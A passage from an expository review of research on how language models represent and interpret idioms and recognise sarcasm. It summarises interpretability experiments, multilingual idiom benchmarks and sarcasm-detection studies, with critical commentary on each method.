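| Direct | Figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the route through "because" favours the figurative reading and the direct route favours the literal one. Their figures support this fairly well for the direct route, where overwriting the literal content lowered the literal score by 0.25 and overwriting the figurative content lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. For the route through "because", the corresponding losses were 0.09 and 0.10, which suggests that it carries both readings about equally.

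Even the difference in the direct route may be partly due to the paraphrases. "Die" shares no words with "kick the bucket", while "kick the container" shares two, so replacing the idiom with "die" is a bigger change and should have a bigger effect. The results do show that the model keeps the literal reading when it retrieves the figurative one, and that both remain until the final prediction.

Keeping both the literal and idiomatic readings is useful because the text that shows which one is meant may come later. In "He kicked the bucket across the yard", a left-to-right model computes its hidden states for "bucket" before it reaches "across" and can't revise them afterward, so the literal reading has to remain available to later tokens.

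When the helpful context comes before the idiom, the model can use it while processing the idiom. Oh and colleagues put "His breath rattled after every step" before some sentences to suggest dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" before others to suggest a real kick. They kept only the cases in which the context moved the scores in the right direction. After a literal context, knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 1 still lowered the figurative score by 0.33, so the model was retrieving the figurative meaning even when the context favored the literal one. Knocking out attention in layers 3 to 7 made the figurative reading more likely. The model apparently retrieves the idiomatic meaning first and then uses attention to the context to correct it.

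The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and on two Qwen 2.5 models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Early layers again retrieved the figurative reading, and the two routes again favoured different readings.

### How "a piece of cake" comes to mean "easy"

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) looked for the figurative meaning in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, using a numerical version of the synonym test. "That was a slice of cake" has nearly the same literal meaning as "That was a piece of cake", but it can't mean "That was easy". If the model has retrieved the idiom's meaning, its hidden states for the "piece" sentence should be closer to those for "That was easy" than its hidden states for the "slice" sentence are.

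Gomes compared the sentences at their last token, the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. By layer 4, the idiom's cosine similarity with "That was easy" had risen to about 0.6, while the versions with near-synonyms stayed below about 0.45. In later layers, all the similarities changed together and the gap stopped growing. Gomes therefore infers that the figurative meaning is in place by layer 4. Three of the eight idioms in the study took until layer 5.

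He and colleagues found that the vector for "grey matter" was often no closer to "brain" than to "silvery material". This seems to conflict with Gomes's result, but the two studies make different comparisons. Gomes shows that "a piece of cake" is closer to "easy" than "a slice of cake" is. "A piece of cake" could still be closer to "a slice of cake" than to "easy", which is the kind of comparison He and colleagues made. They also averaged over all the tokens of a compound and over the last four layers, so they would have missed much of a change that happens early and at the last token.

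Gomes then searched for the connections between tokens that produce the change:

1. Run the model on the idiom and on a version with a near-synonym, and record the internal activity for both.
2. Take one connection in the idiom run, such as the input to an attention head at "cake" from the token "piece", and replace its activity with that from the other run.
3. Measure how much this changes the cosine with "That was easy" at layer 4.
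4. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the original connection and count it as part of the circuit.
5. Repeat for every connection, working backwards from layer 4.

The connections that remain form a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough to preserve most of the effect. Gomes repeated the search with "slice" and "chunk" in place of "piece" and with "pie" and "cupcake" in place of "cake", and merged the results.

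In "a piece of cake", all the important exchanges between tokens took place in layers 0 to 2, almost all of them at the last token, although the figurative meaning did not become visible until layers 3 and 4. The concentration at the last token makes sense for a left-to-right model, since "a piece of" could continue with "paper" or "advice", and processing the idiom before "cake" appears would usually be unnecessary computation.

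Some attention heads were important for several idioms. The clearest case was head 0 in layer 2, which contributed to six of the eight idioms, including "kicked the bucket", "hit the sack" and "under the weather", but not "a piece of cake". Gomes calls these heads "Idiom Heads" and tested whether they respond to a general sign that a phrase is an idiom.

An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector from the later token and a key vector from the earlier one. The larger the dot product, the more the later token attends to the earlier one. If idioms shared a common direction, words from different idioms would also have large dot products with each other. The table gives the dot products for head 0 in layer 2, with queries from the nouns and keys from the verbs.

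| | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

Each noun best matches the verb of its own idiom. "Boat" matches "missed" but not "hit" or "faced", so the attention head seems to have learned particular word pairs rather than a general property of idioms. This is closer to a list of exceptions than a rule, even though the same head handles several idioms.

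The head also matches "kicked" with words similar to "bucket". When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average match was still 66, compared with 72 for the original. Replacing "kicked" with "booted" or "punched" reduced the match to 28. This head therefore can't explain why "kick the pail" doesn't mean "die", and some other part of the model must distinguish "bucket" from "pail".

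The search also probably misses the step that adds the idiom's meaning, because it covers only exchanges between tokens, not the feed-forward networks that process each token separately. In the invented example, it would find the head that passes information about "kick" to "bucket", but not the unit that adds the vector for dying. The knockouts by Oh and colleagues suggest that the early feed-forward networks supply this meaning, though in a different model.

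Hidden states may have a direction that separates figurative from literal language more broadly, even if idioms have no common direction in this head. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), shifting a model's hidden states towards concrete meanings led it to rewrite figurative sentences literally about 70% of the time. The opposite shift was less effective. The experiment concerned figurative uses of nouns. Shifting hidden states towards concrete meanings could also favour a literal reading without affecting how the model retrieves idioms.

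### Later work on layers and decomposability

In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 ordinary ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the main model in Oh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16. But in Gemma 3 1B, it was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell to about chance by the last layer.

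At the input, the tokens have not yet exchanged any information, so the classifier can only be using the words themselves. Twenty idiomatic sentences will almost inevitably differ in vocabulary from 20 ordinary ones, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model has recognised the idioms. The late peak in Llama is consistent with early retrieval, because a classifier at layer 12 can detect something that the model retrieved at layer 1 and kept. But the contrast between two models of about the same size is a reason not to assume that every transformer uses its layers in the same way.

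Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, investigated whether models treat decomposable idioms such as "pull strings" differently from non-decomposable ones such as "kick the bucket". They used versions of BERT and its successor ModernBERT. For each idiom, they compared a sentence containing it with a plain paraphrase, then hid the idiom's words one at a time and measured how much the similarity changed:

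Δ(word) = | sim(sentence, paraphrase) − sim(sentence without the word, paraphrase) |

They combined the changes in similarity from hiding each of an idiom's words into a decomposability score, assuming that a word matters more if it carries part of the meaning. The best of many versions of this score had a correlation of only 0.24 with human ratings of 90 idioms. One likely reason is that hiding "bucket" makes "kick the bucket" hard to recognise, which could change the similarity a lot even though "bucket" carries no part of the meaning. The score may therefore confuse words that contribute to the meaning with words that only identify the idiom.

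Their results for the human ratings don't depend on this measure. Mi and colleagues found no significant relationship between how decomposable people rated the 90 idioms and the variety of constructions in which the idioms occurred on the web, although Nunberg and colleagues had argued that decomposable idioms are grammatically more flexible. People did rate more frequent idioms as less decomposable. Scores from one version of BERT showed the same pattern, but scores from the other models didn't. Mi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people and models tend to store common idioms as wholes.

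They also measured how similar sentences with idioms were to their paraphrases in two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, at 100 stages of training. An idiom's frequency, predictability and decomposability all affected this similarity, but less as training went on. The effect of decomposability changed most. But the decomposability scores came from BERT, so it isn't clear whether this reflects how the idioms' meanings divide among their words or how much each word helps to identify the idiom.

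### How far to trust the interventions

Knockouts and transplants give better evidence of cause than correlations do, but they put a model into states that it would never reach by itself. No sentence produces the average of 245 idioms at one layer and "kick the bucket" at the layer before. A change in the output may therefore come partly from the model's reaction to an unnatural vector, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. The results can also depend on details of the method, including the choice of prompts, the size of the transplanted part and the measure of success, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies transplants to computer code. Gomes, for example, set the thresholds for the circuit search partly by judgment.

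Oh and colleagues allow each idiom only two readings, literal and figurative. "Break the ice" can mean starting a conversation or easing tension, and their figurative score doesn't distinguish the two. Their method shows that a model favours a figurative continuation, but not how precisely it represents the idiom's meaning.

The idioms are also mostly familiar ones that appear many times in training data. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), models were notably more accurate on idioms they had memorised than on others. A model may have to infer a rare idiom's meaning from context, and nobody has shown that the same early layers would do this. The models in these intervention experiments are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The results for Llama and Qwen agree at that size, but this doesn't establish that much larger models work the same way.

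### Comparison with human readers

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people understand idioms. On the literal-first account, readers try the literal reading first and turn to a mental list of idioms only if that reading makes no sense. Idioms should then take longer to read than literal phrases, but people often read them faster. Another account is that readers retrieve idioms whole, like long words, while they are still working out the literal meaning. On the direct-access account, readers can skip the literal meaning if the idiom is familiar or the context is clear enough.

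The long-word account best fits the models in these experiments, which retrieve the figurative meaning early but keep the literal one available. The literal-first account fits badly, because Llama retrieves the figurative meaning even when the literal reading fits the preceding context. People also tend to interpret familiar idioms figuratively when a speaker means them literally. The evidence against direct access is weaker, because Oh and colleagues chose idioms with plausible literal readings. A model might make less use of literal meaning for an idiom like "by and large", which hardly has a literal reading.

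A transformer runs through all its layers at every token, however, so retrieval in layer 1 doesn't correspond to the first moments after someone sees an idiom. It is safer to compare the word at which recognition happens in the model with the word at which it happens in a reader.

Cristina Cacciari and Patrizia Tabossi proposed in 1988 that people process an idiom like any other phrase until they have enough of it to recognise the idiom, a point they called the key. Gomes's circuits seem to fit this account, with the last word as the key, but Gomes measured the meaning only at the last word and chose short idioms that are hard to recognise sooner. The models studied by Haviv and colleagues must have recognised "make a mountain out of a" before the last word, because they could supply "molehill". The position of the key may therefore depend on the idiom in models, as it does in people.

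The original version of the key account also predicted that people would stop processing words literally once they had recognised the idiom, but later experiments found that the literal meanings remain active. The literal reading also persists in Llama after the model has retrieved the figurative one, though the cause may be different. Llama can't revise its hidden states for earlier words, while a person who reads "He kicked the bucket across the yard" can look back.

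## How well language models interpret idioms in context

A model that has stored the meaning of "kick the bucket" can still misread a sentence about someone kicking an actual bucket. Interpreting an idiom in context requires recalling its meaning, finding it in the text, and deciding whether it is used literally or figuratively. Many tests mix these abilities, so a single score for "idiom understanding" is hard to interpret. The newest models these tests cover are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since. The low scores reported below therefore apply only to the models named, and newer ones may do better.

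### Knowing what an idiom means

One can test whether a model knows an idiom by asking what it means without any context. *Memorization or Reasoning?* used this method with MIDAS, a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. The paper found that models do better on memorised idioms.

Each question has five options, which are the idiom's correct meaning and four meanings of other idioms. Two of those four were chosen for their similarity to the idiom's words and two for their similarity to its true meaning. The researchers asked every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted an idiom as correct only if the model was right all three times.

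To measure memorisation, they used a completion test like Haviv and colleagues', in which the model must supply an idiom's last word. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The last two columns cover only idioms that suit the completion test, so they don't average out to the first column.

| Language | Accuracy, all idioms | Accuracy, last word recalled | Accuracy, last word not recalled |
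|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| German | 88% | 92% | 86% |
| Chinese | 91% | 93% | 80% |
| Korean | 73% | 83% | 73% |
| Arabic | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Turkish | 72% | 86% | 72% |

GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 90% of the English idioms that it couldn't complete. It may have worked out many of these meanings, but it is also quite plausible that it knew the idioms and the completion test failed to detect this. In English and Korean, GPT-4o had the lowest recall of the four models but the highest accuracy. The completion test was also stricter for GPT-4o. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-32B and Aya-Expanse-32B, got credit if the first token of the right word was among their five most probable next tokens, while GPT-4o's answer had to start with that token in at least one of five nearly identical runs.

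### Reasoning from the parts, or easier idioms?

*Memorization or Reasoning?* also tested whether models work out an idiom's meaning from its words. The researchers gave each model an idiom and its meaning, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how easily someone could infer the meaning from the words. They then compared the ratings for idioms the model had got right with the ratings for those it had got wrong.

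Idioms with correct answers had higher ratings than those with wrong answers for every model in every language. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-32B, whose English ratings averaged 2.40 for correct answers and 1.68 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.72 points on a scale from 1 to 5. As a percentage, Qwen's gap was 43% in English and 44% in Arabic, compared with 29% and 14% for GPT-4o and 13% and 10% for Aya-Expanse. The difference in points is a clearer measure because the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice to start the scale at 1. On a scale from 0 to 4, Qwen's English gap would be over 100%.

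The researchers conclude that models use compositional reasoning as well as memory. The result fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if transparent idioms were easier to answer in a multiple-choice test. For example, "paint a rosy picture" means to describe a situation optimistically. A model could pick this option because "rosy" is associated with optimism, without combining "rosy" with "paint" and "picture".

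The ratings may also depend on the model's familiarity with the idiom. The models were given each idiom's meaning before rating it, and explaining a meaning afterwards is easier than predicting it, as Goldberg's examples of phrasal verbs showed. A model that has often encountered an idiom may rate its meaning as more natural, and familiarity would then cause both the high rating and the right answer.

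The study analyses memorisation and compositionality separately, so it can't rule out that the transparent idioms were also the memorised ones. A better test would use only idioms that the model hasn't memorised, with transparency rated by people who had never encountered them. If transparency still predicted correct answers, memorisation would be a much less likely explanation.

There is better evidence that models use context. Adding an example sentence raised the accuracy of all the models tested. Aya-Expanse improved most in Korean and Turkish, where it had memorised fewer idioms than in English, German or Chinese.

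### Finding an idiom in running text

Ordinary text doesn't mark its idioms, so a model has to find them as well as interpret them. *Revisiting a Pain in the Neck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines existing English datasets into SemanticQA, a benchmark that tests finding a phrase separately from interpreting it. It covers idioms, noun compounds, verbal constructions and collocations (habitual pairings such as "heavy rain", in which "heavy" means intense).

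In the finding tasks, the model must reproduce exactly the words annotators marked, and even one extra word counts as a failure. The table shows accuracy in percent. The prompts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, included five worked examples before each question. The human scores come from three linguistics students who each answered 100 questions per task.

| Phrase type | Task | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
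|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | Choose the meaning in context | 71 | 85 | 78 |
| Idioms | Find the phrase | 87 | 79 | 72 |
| Noun compounds | Judge compositionality | 71 | 67 | 70 |
| Noun compounds | Find the phrase | 73 | 79 | 62 |
| Collocations | Name the relation between the words | 47 | 84 | 76 |
| Collocations | Find the phrase | 50 | 69 | 73 |
| Phrasal verbs | Find the phrase | 85 | 75 | 82 |
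| Verbs such as "give" in "give advice" | Find the phrase | 55 | 38 | 37 |
| Verbal idioms | Find the phrase | 78 | 51 | 48 |

Liu and colleagues warn against comparing phrase types, because the datasets come from different sources and vary in difficulty. Comparing people and models on the same task is safer. GPT-5 was better than the students at choosing an idiom's meaning but worse at finding idioms, and much worse at finding verbal ones.

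Some of these failures probably come from different criteria for what counts as a phrase or where it begins and ends. When the researchers added a definition of the type of phrase they wanted to a prompt without worked examples, GPT-5's accuracy on verbal phrases rose from 52% to 60%. A definition would help less if the model were missing the phrases altogether.

Liu and colleagues also had models explain idioms in their own words, and scored the explanations by how closely the wording matched a reference answer. The linguistics students scored 20.5 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 22.5. The students surely understood far more than a fifth of the idioms, so the score is a poor measure of whether an explanation is right.

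### Same words, different context

After identifying "kick the bucket" as an idiom that can mean "die", a model must still determine whether a given sentence uses it idiomatically or literally. Models did well on earlier tests of this, but the wording of the test sentences may have helped them. The largest collection, MAGPIE, has 56,622 sentences, and most of its literal examples alter the idiom, as in "He kicked the tin bucket angrily". A model could therefore classify many sentences correctly by checking whether the phrase had its usual form.

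Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, removed this clue by building DICE, a dataset of 402 expressions that keep the same form in literal and figurative sentences. For example, "against the grain" describes sanding wood in one sentence and acting against one's inclinations in another. The figurative sentences come from existing collections. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, and four annotators trained in linguistics rejected any that could still be read figuratively. The final set has 1,033 sentences of each kind.

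Under the main measure, the strict score, a model gets credit for an expression only if it correctly classifies every sentence containing it, both literal and figurative. The scores below are averages over three versions of the prompt, none with worked examples. The last column is a rough estimate of the strict score a model would get if its errors were spread randomly across sentences, given that each expression occurs in about five. For a model that classifies 88.5% of sentences correctly, the estimate is 0.885 to the fifth power, or 54%.

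| Model | Sentences right | Expressions with every sentence right | Expected with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 49% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 34% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70% | 22% | 16% |

The drop from the first column to the second is no larger than errors scattered at random would produce, so it is weak evidence for Mi and colleagues' interpretation that models rely on shallow shortcuts and don't use context effectively. If anything, the models were slightly more consistent than expected from their accuracy, because their errors cluster on certain expressions. Their accuracy is better evidence of a problem. These models, all from 2022 to 2024, misclassified between one in nine and one in three sentences.

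The weaker models tended to favour the figurative reading. Llama 2 70B classified every figurative sentence correctly for 93% of the expressions, but every literal sentence correctly for only 25%. The strongest models did not show this bias. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 79% and 80%.

Mi and colleagues estimated how common each expression is from 52 billion words of web text. As frequency rose, models tended to get better at literal uses and worse at figurative ones, with no consistent effect on overall accuracy. Models that mostly recited memorised meanings should instead do best on the figurative uses of common idioms. However, the counts include both kinds of use, so an expression may be frequent because people often mean it literally. A model that has learned this would show the same pattern.

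Llama models were also more accurate on sentences to which they assigned higher probability, especially literal ones. Flan-T5, an older model family, showed either no such effect or the reverse. Mi and colleagues suspect that the Llama models rely on familiarity instead of reasoning about context, although improbable sentences may also be harder to understand.

DICE controls the wording of the idiom but not the rest of the sentence. The literal sentences average 15 words and come from GPT-4, while the figurative ones average 28 words and come mostly from real text. A model that is only prompted can't learn which style goes with which answer, but a classifier trained on DICE could, and its score would then overstate how well it uses context.

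### Whether reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning seems suited to deciding between two readings of an idiom, because a model could define the idiom and then check which meaning fits the context. Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2026), in *Stands to Reason*, tested this with open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to write out their reasoning from examples produced by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. They compared each model with the one it was built from, on DICE and three other datasets.

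The larger models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.02 to 0.04 on average across the four datasets. On DICE, the 70-billion-parameter model went from 0.82 to 0.86, while the 32-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.87. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.71 to 0.46, but reasoning probably didn't cause the drop, because the model's developers had first retrained it on mathematics, and that version already scored only 0.51.

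Three of the researchers then read samples of the reasoning. The larger models usually defined the idiom correctly, even when their final answer was wrong. Their mistakes came more often from misapplying the definition to the context. The smallest model often failed to define the idiom correctly.

Supplying definitions produced a similar contrast. It raised the scores of the two smallest models on FLUTE, a dataset where models judge whether a paraphrase of a sentence with an idiom is correct, but made no difference on DICE. One would expect this if FLUTE tests knowledge of the meaning and DICE tests the use of context. However, the two models were close to guessing on DICE, so they may have been too weak to benefit from any help.

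The researchers also found a problem with the test when they examined 15 answers from each model that DICE had counted as wrong. For the three largest models, they judged six or seven of the 15 to be valid, because the sentence was ambiguous or had the wrong label. If that sample is typical, the real error rate of the 32-billion-parameter model is about 7% rather than 13%. The strict scores of good models would also be too low, because a single bad label makes a model fail the whole expression.

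*Memorization or Reasoning?* found a clearer benefit from reasoning on its questions about meaning. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, did better with its reasoning switched on than off in all six languages. It also did better than Qwen2.5-32B. Telling Qwen2.5-32B to think step by step raised its accuracy in Korean and Turkish but lowered it in the other four languages. Training a model to reason seems to help more than instructing it to.

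### When the familiar meaning is the wrong one

DICE is limited to English. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 2,278 idioms in 18 other languages and dialects, including Chinese, Russian and Yoruba. Native speakers wrote sentences for each idiom and corrected short dialogues drafted by GPT-5. About 80% of the idioms appear in both figurative and literal contexts. The model chooses between the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each.

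| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative meaning, without context | 89% | 95% |
| Figurative use in context | 91% | 96% |
| Literal use in context | 53% | 51% |

Both models had learned most of the idioms but chose the wrong meaning for about half of the literal uses. Without context, they also favoured figurative meanings. Mixtral, an older open model with almost no bias toward either meaning, had the highest accuracy on literal uses, at 64%.

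The wording of the question, "What does the phrase mean?", may have contributed to the errors, because someone who has understood a sentence about a real bucket might still answer that "kick the bucket" means to die. Almheiri and colleagues also acknowledge that the literal option doesn't always fit the separate sentence, particularly in Japanese, because they wrote the answer options for the dialogues.

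These flaws can't explain all of the models' errors, because native speakers averaged 94% in nine of the languages, while the best commercial model in each averaged 81% on the same questions. In Russian, people scored 99%, the best commercial model 65%, and an open model 86%. There was no human comparison for Chinese, which supplies nearly half of the idioms in the group of languages where GPT-5.2 did worst on literal uses.

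A test with pictures produced the opposite pattern. In the AdMIRe competitions, a system reads a sentence containing an expression such as "green fingers" and ranks five images by how well they show its meaning in that sentence. Two images show the figurative meaning and two show the literal meaning, with one strong and one mild example of each, and the fifth is unrelated. *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (2025) reports that the best systems in the first round matched human performance in English and Portuguese, though the main English test had only 15 items.

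*MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which covered 15 languages and left out English. The organisers released training examples only in English and Brazilian Portuguese. The winning system used GPT-5.1 to analyse the sentence and Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the images. It put the right image first 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Choosing the mildly figurative image instead of the strongly figurative one counted as a miss, so the system probably recognised the right sense more than 60% of the time.

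The winning system was right on 67% of literal items and 55% of idiomatic ones, and most other systems also did better on literal items. The winner's overall accuracy fell only to 56% when it used captions alone, so most of its success didn't depend on the pictures.

The two results are compatible if a model's choice of reading depends on which answers are easy to recognise. A written definition of an idiom closely matches what a model learned in training, which makes the model more likely to choose it even when it is wrong. In a picture, a literal object such as a green finger is easy to identify, while a talent for gardening has to be inferred from a man tending a flower bed. Neither test supports a general claim that models take idioms too literally or too figuratively.

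### Idioms with little training data

A model is least likely to have memorised rare idioms and idioms in languages with little text online. In Almheiri and colleagues' test without context, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 98% in Chinese, Japanese and Russian but 84% in the 12 languages with the fewest resources. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the figures were 96% and 67%. When the researchers supplied a usage example and the meaning in English, Gemma's accuracy in those 12 languages rose to 91%. They call this condition reasoning, but the prompt already contains the meaning, so the model mainly has to match it to the right option.

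Language models' scores on Bangla idioms depend heavily on the test. Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, collected 10,822 idioms and tested eight models on samples of 1,000 items. When models had to choose the meaning from four options, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 76%, followed by Llama 4 Scout with 74%. The wrong options were meanings of randomly chosen idioms, so a model could often eliminate them without knowing the answer. When several options could be correct and the model had to find them all, Gemini's score fell to 55%.

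A few months earlier, Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) reported much lower scores for the same language in *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*. None of the 30 models they tested scored above 50% at inferring figurative meanings, compared with 83% for people. The two studies used models of broadly the same generation, so differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap.

In Bangla too, finding idioms was harder than choosing their meanings. The best model, Kimi K2, recovered only 48% of the words in the marked idioms, even after seeing five examples. A common mistake was to include neighbouring words, for example by marking "the roaming of the clever ones" when the idiom was only the word for "clever".

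Akter and colleagues' human evaluation contradicts their claim that Phi-4-mini, a small model, is the best at paraphrasing idiomatic sentences. Three native speakers rated samples of the paraphrases from 0 to 2, and gave Kimi K2 an average of 1.44, Gemini 1.38 and Phi-4-mini 1.15. Phi-4-mini scored best on automatic measures, some of which give higher scores for using the same words as a reference sentence. One of these had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human ratings.

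Context can make up for some of the missing knowledge, but not for every model. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) tested models on Moroccan Arabic expressions that each have two possible meanings, first alone and then in context. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45% without context and 67% with it, while GPT-4.1, an older model, went only from 61% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so Claude's score without context suggests that the wrong options misled it.

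## How well language models recognise sarcasm

Sentiment analysis is the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Simple programs do this by adding up a fixed score for each word. If "great" counts as +3 and "broke" as −2, then "Great job, you broke it again" scores +1, or mild praise. Both word scores are reasonable, but the sentence is a complaint.

### When sentiment doesn't add up

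Dankers and Lucas (2023), in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, measured how far the sentiment of a phrase can depart from what its parts suggest. They took phrases from film reviews and split each in two, for example into "all the excitement" and "of eating oatmeal". They then made six control phrases for each one by replacing either half with something of the same grammatical type and similar sentiment. People rated the phrases from 0 (very negative) to 6 (very positive), with three ratings for each. The score for the first half, A, of a phrase AB is

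score(A) = s(AB) − average of s(A₁B), s(A₂B) and s(A₃B)

where s is the average rating and A₁ to A₃ are the replacements for A. The score for B works in the same way, and the larger of the two, ignoring the sign, represents the phrase. In the table, "expected" is the average rating of the control phrases behind that score. The last column gives the ratings predicted by RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT.

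| Phrase | Expected | People | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nearly terminal case of the cutes | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| the franchise's best years are long past | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| all the excitement of eating oatmeal | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| a pressure cooker of horrified awe | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Such large departures were rare. Of the 259 phrases, 192 came within one point of the expected rating. Each phrase had three ratings, so some of the smaller departures are probably noise. Phrases that combined a positive half with a negative one were the least predictable, and figurative phrases were unusually common among the exceptions.

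The oatmeal phrase is the closest of the four to sarcasm. A reader has to know that eating oatmeal is dull, which a single sentiment score for "of eating oatmeal" doesn't convey. Dankers and Lucas accept that a richer representation of the parts could make such phrases compositional, so their result concerns adding up sentiment, not meaning in general.

The best of eight models from the RoBERTa family, all small by current standards, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human scores. On the 67 least predictable phrases, RoBERTa-large's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

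Teaching a model the sentiment of phrases doesn't seem to help it recognise irony. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compared BERT trained on 155,019 labelled phrases with BERT trained on 8,544 whole sentences. The model trained on phrases was better at handling negation and amplifiers but worse at irony. This would be expected if the parts of an ironic sentence keep their ordinary sentiment.

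### Who decides what is sarcastic

Sarcasm depends on what the speaker intended, and readers can only infer that. The hashtag #sarcasm provides labels that are easy to collect and come from the author. But authors probably add it most often when they expect readers to miss the sarcasm, and a dataset that relies on it will count many other sarcastic posts as sincere.

*CS-UM6P at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022) describes iSarcasmEval, a 2022 competition whose organisers had people label their own tweets as sarcastic or not. Of the 3,468 English training tweets, 867 were sarcastic. The data also include a sincere rewording of each sarcastic tweet, and one task was to tell the two apart. The writers' own labels establish what they meant, but a reader may still be unable to work it out from the tweet alone.

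Readers do not always agree on whether a text is sarcastic. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected online reviews and comments in Australian, Indian and British English, and had a second person relabel 50 texts from each variety. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.47 to 0.63 for sarcasm, compared with 0.61 to 0.79 for whether a text was positive or negative.

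When annotators disagree, researchers have to choose how many votes are needed to label a text sarcastic. The choice affects which classifier scores best. In *Facebook Reaction-Based Emotion Classifier as Cue for Sarcasm Detection* (2018), one classifier rarely labelled texts sarcastic, so its accuracy improved when all three annotators had to agree and fewer texts counted as sarcastic.

Many datasets leave out the context needed to tell a sarcastic remark from a sincere one. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that a model's answer on a subjective task can be a plausible interpretation even when it doesn't match the label.

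Good models from 2025 can reliably recognise sarcasm when the labels are clear, but some of the cheapest can't. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) tests models on sorting posts into categories, and has a separate set of posts with "hard sarcasm". Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of these and GPT-5 Mini recognised 99%, but GPT-4o-mini recognised only 26% and GPT-5 Nano 5%. Gemini also matched 99.6% of the labels in the whole benchmark, so it wasn't just calling everything sarcastic. Scores this high would be hard to reach on posts like those that Srirag and colleagues' annotators disagreed about.

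### Sarcasm or just the wrong caption?

Sarcasm often involves a clash between the words and the situation, but so does a simple mistake. A model that equates sarcasm with any clash could do well on most tests. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, designed a test to expose this, using 1,000 images from social media with three captions each:

- the original sarcastic caption
- a literal description of the image
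- a literal description of a different but similar-looking image

The second and third captions are both sincere, but the third doesn't fit the image. The model has to classify each caption as sarcastic or not with respect to the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of caption and the percentage of images for which all three answers were correct. Guessing would give 50% and 12.5%.

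| | Sarcastic | Literal | Mismatched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8 | 94 | 98 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14 | 85 | 99 | 6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10 | 39 | 97 | 3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 63 | 43 | 86 | 19 |
| Phi-3.5-vision (4.2B) | 79 | 73 | 70 | 46 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87 | 83 | 86 | 64 |
| People | 72 | 94 | 100 | 68 |

Mukhametsharip and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy overestimates how well models understand the relation between image and caption. This fairly describes the first three models, which nearly always answered "no" to the sarcastic captions. But, as with the strict scores on DICE, the drop from single answers to all three does not by itself show poor understanding. If its errors were independent, Qwen3-VL-32B would get all three answers right for 62% of images, and it got 64%. Its 64% is close to the human score, which comes from two annotators and a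 smaller sample of 400 image–caption pairs.

People also missed more than a quarter of the captions labelled sarcastic. The two annotators agreed on 77.5% of their sarcasm judgments (kappa = 0.52), so readers may not be able to recognise some captions as sarcastic without knowing who posted them.

A model that keeps answering "no" may still have some information about which captions are sarcastic. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no":

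score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

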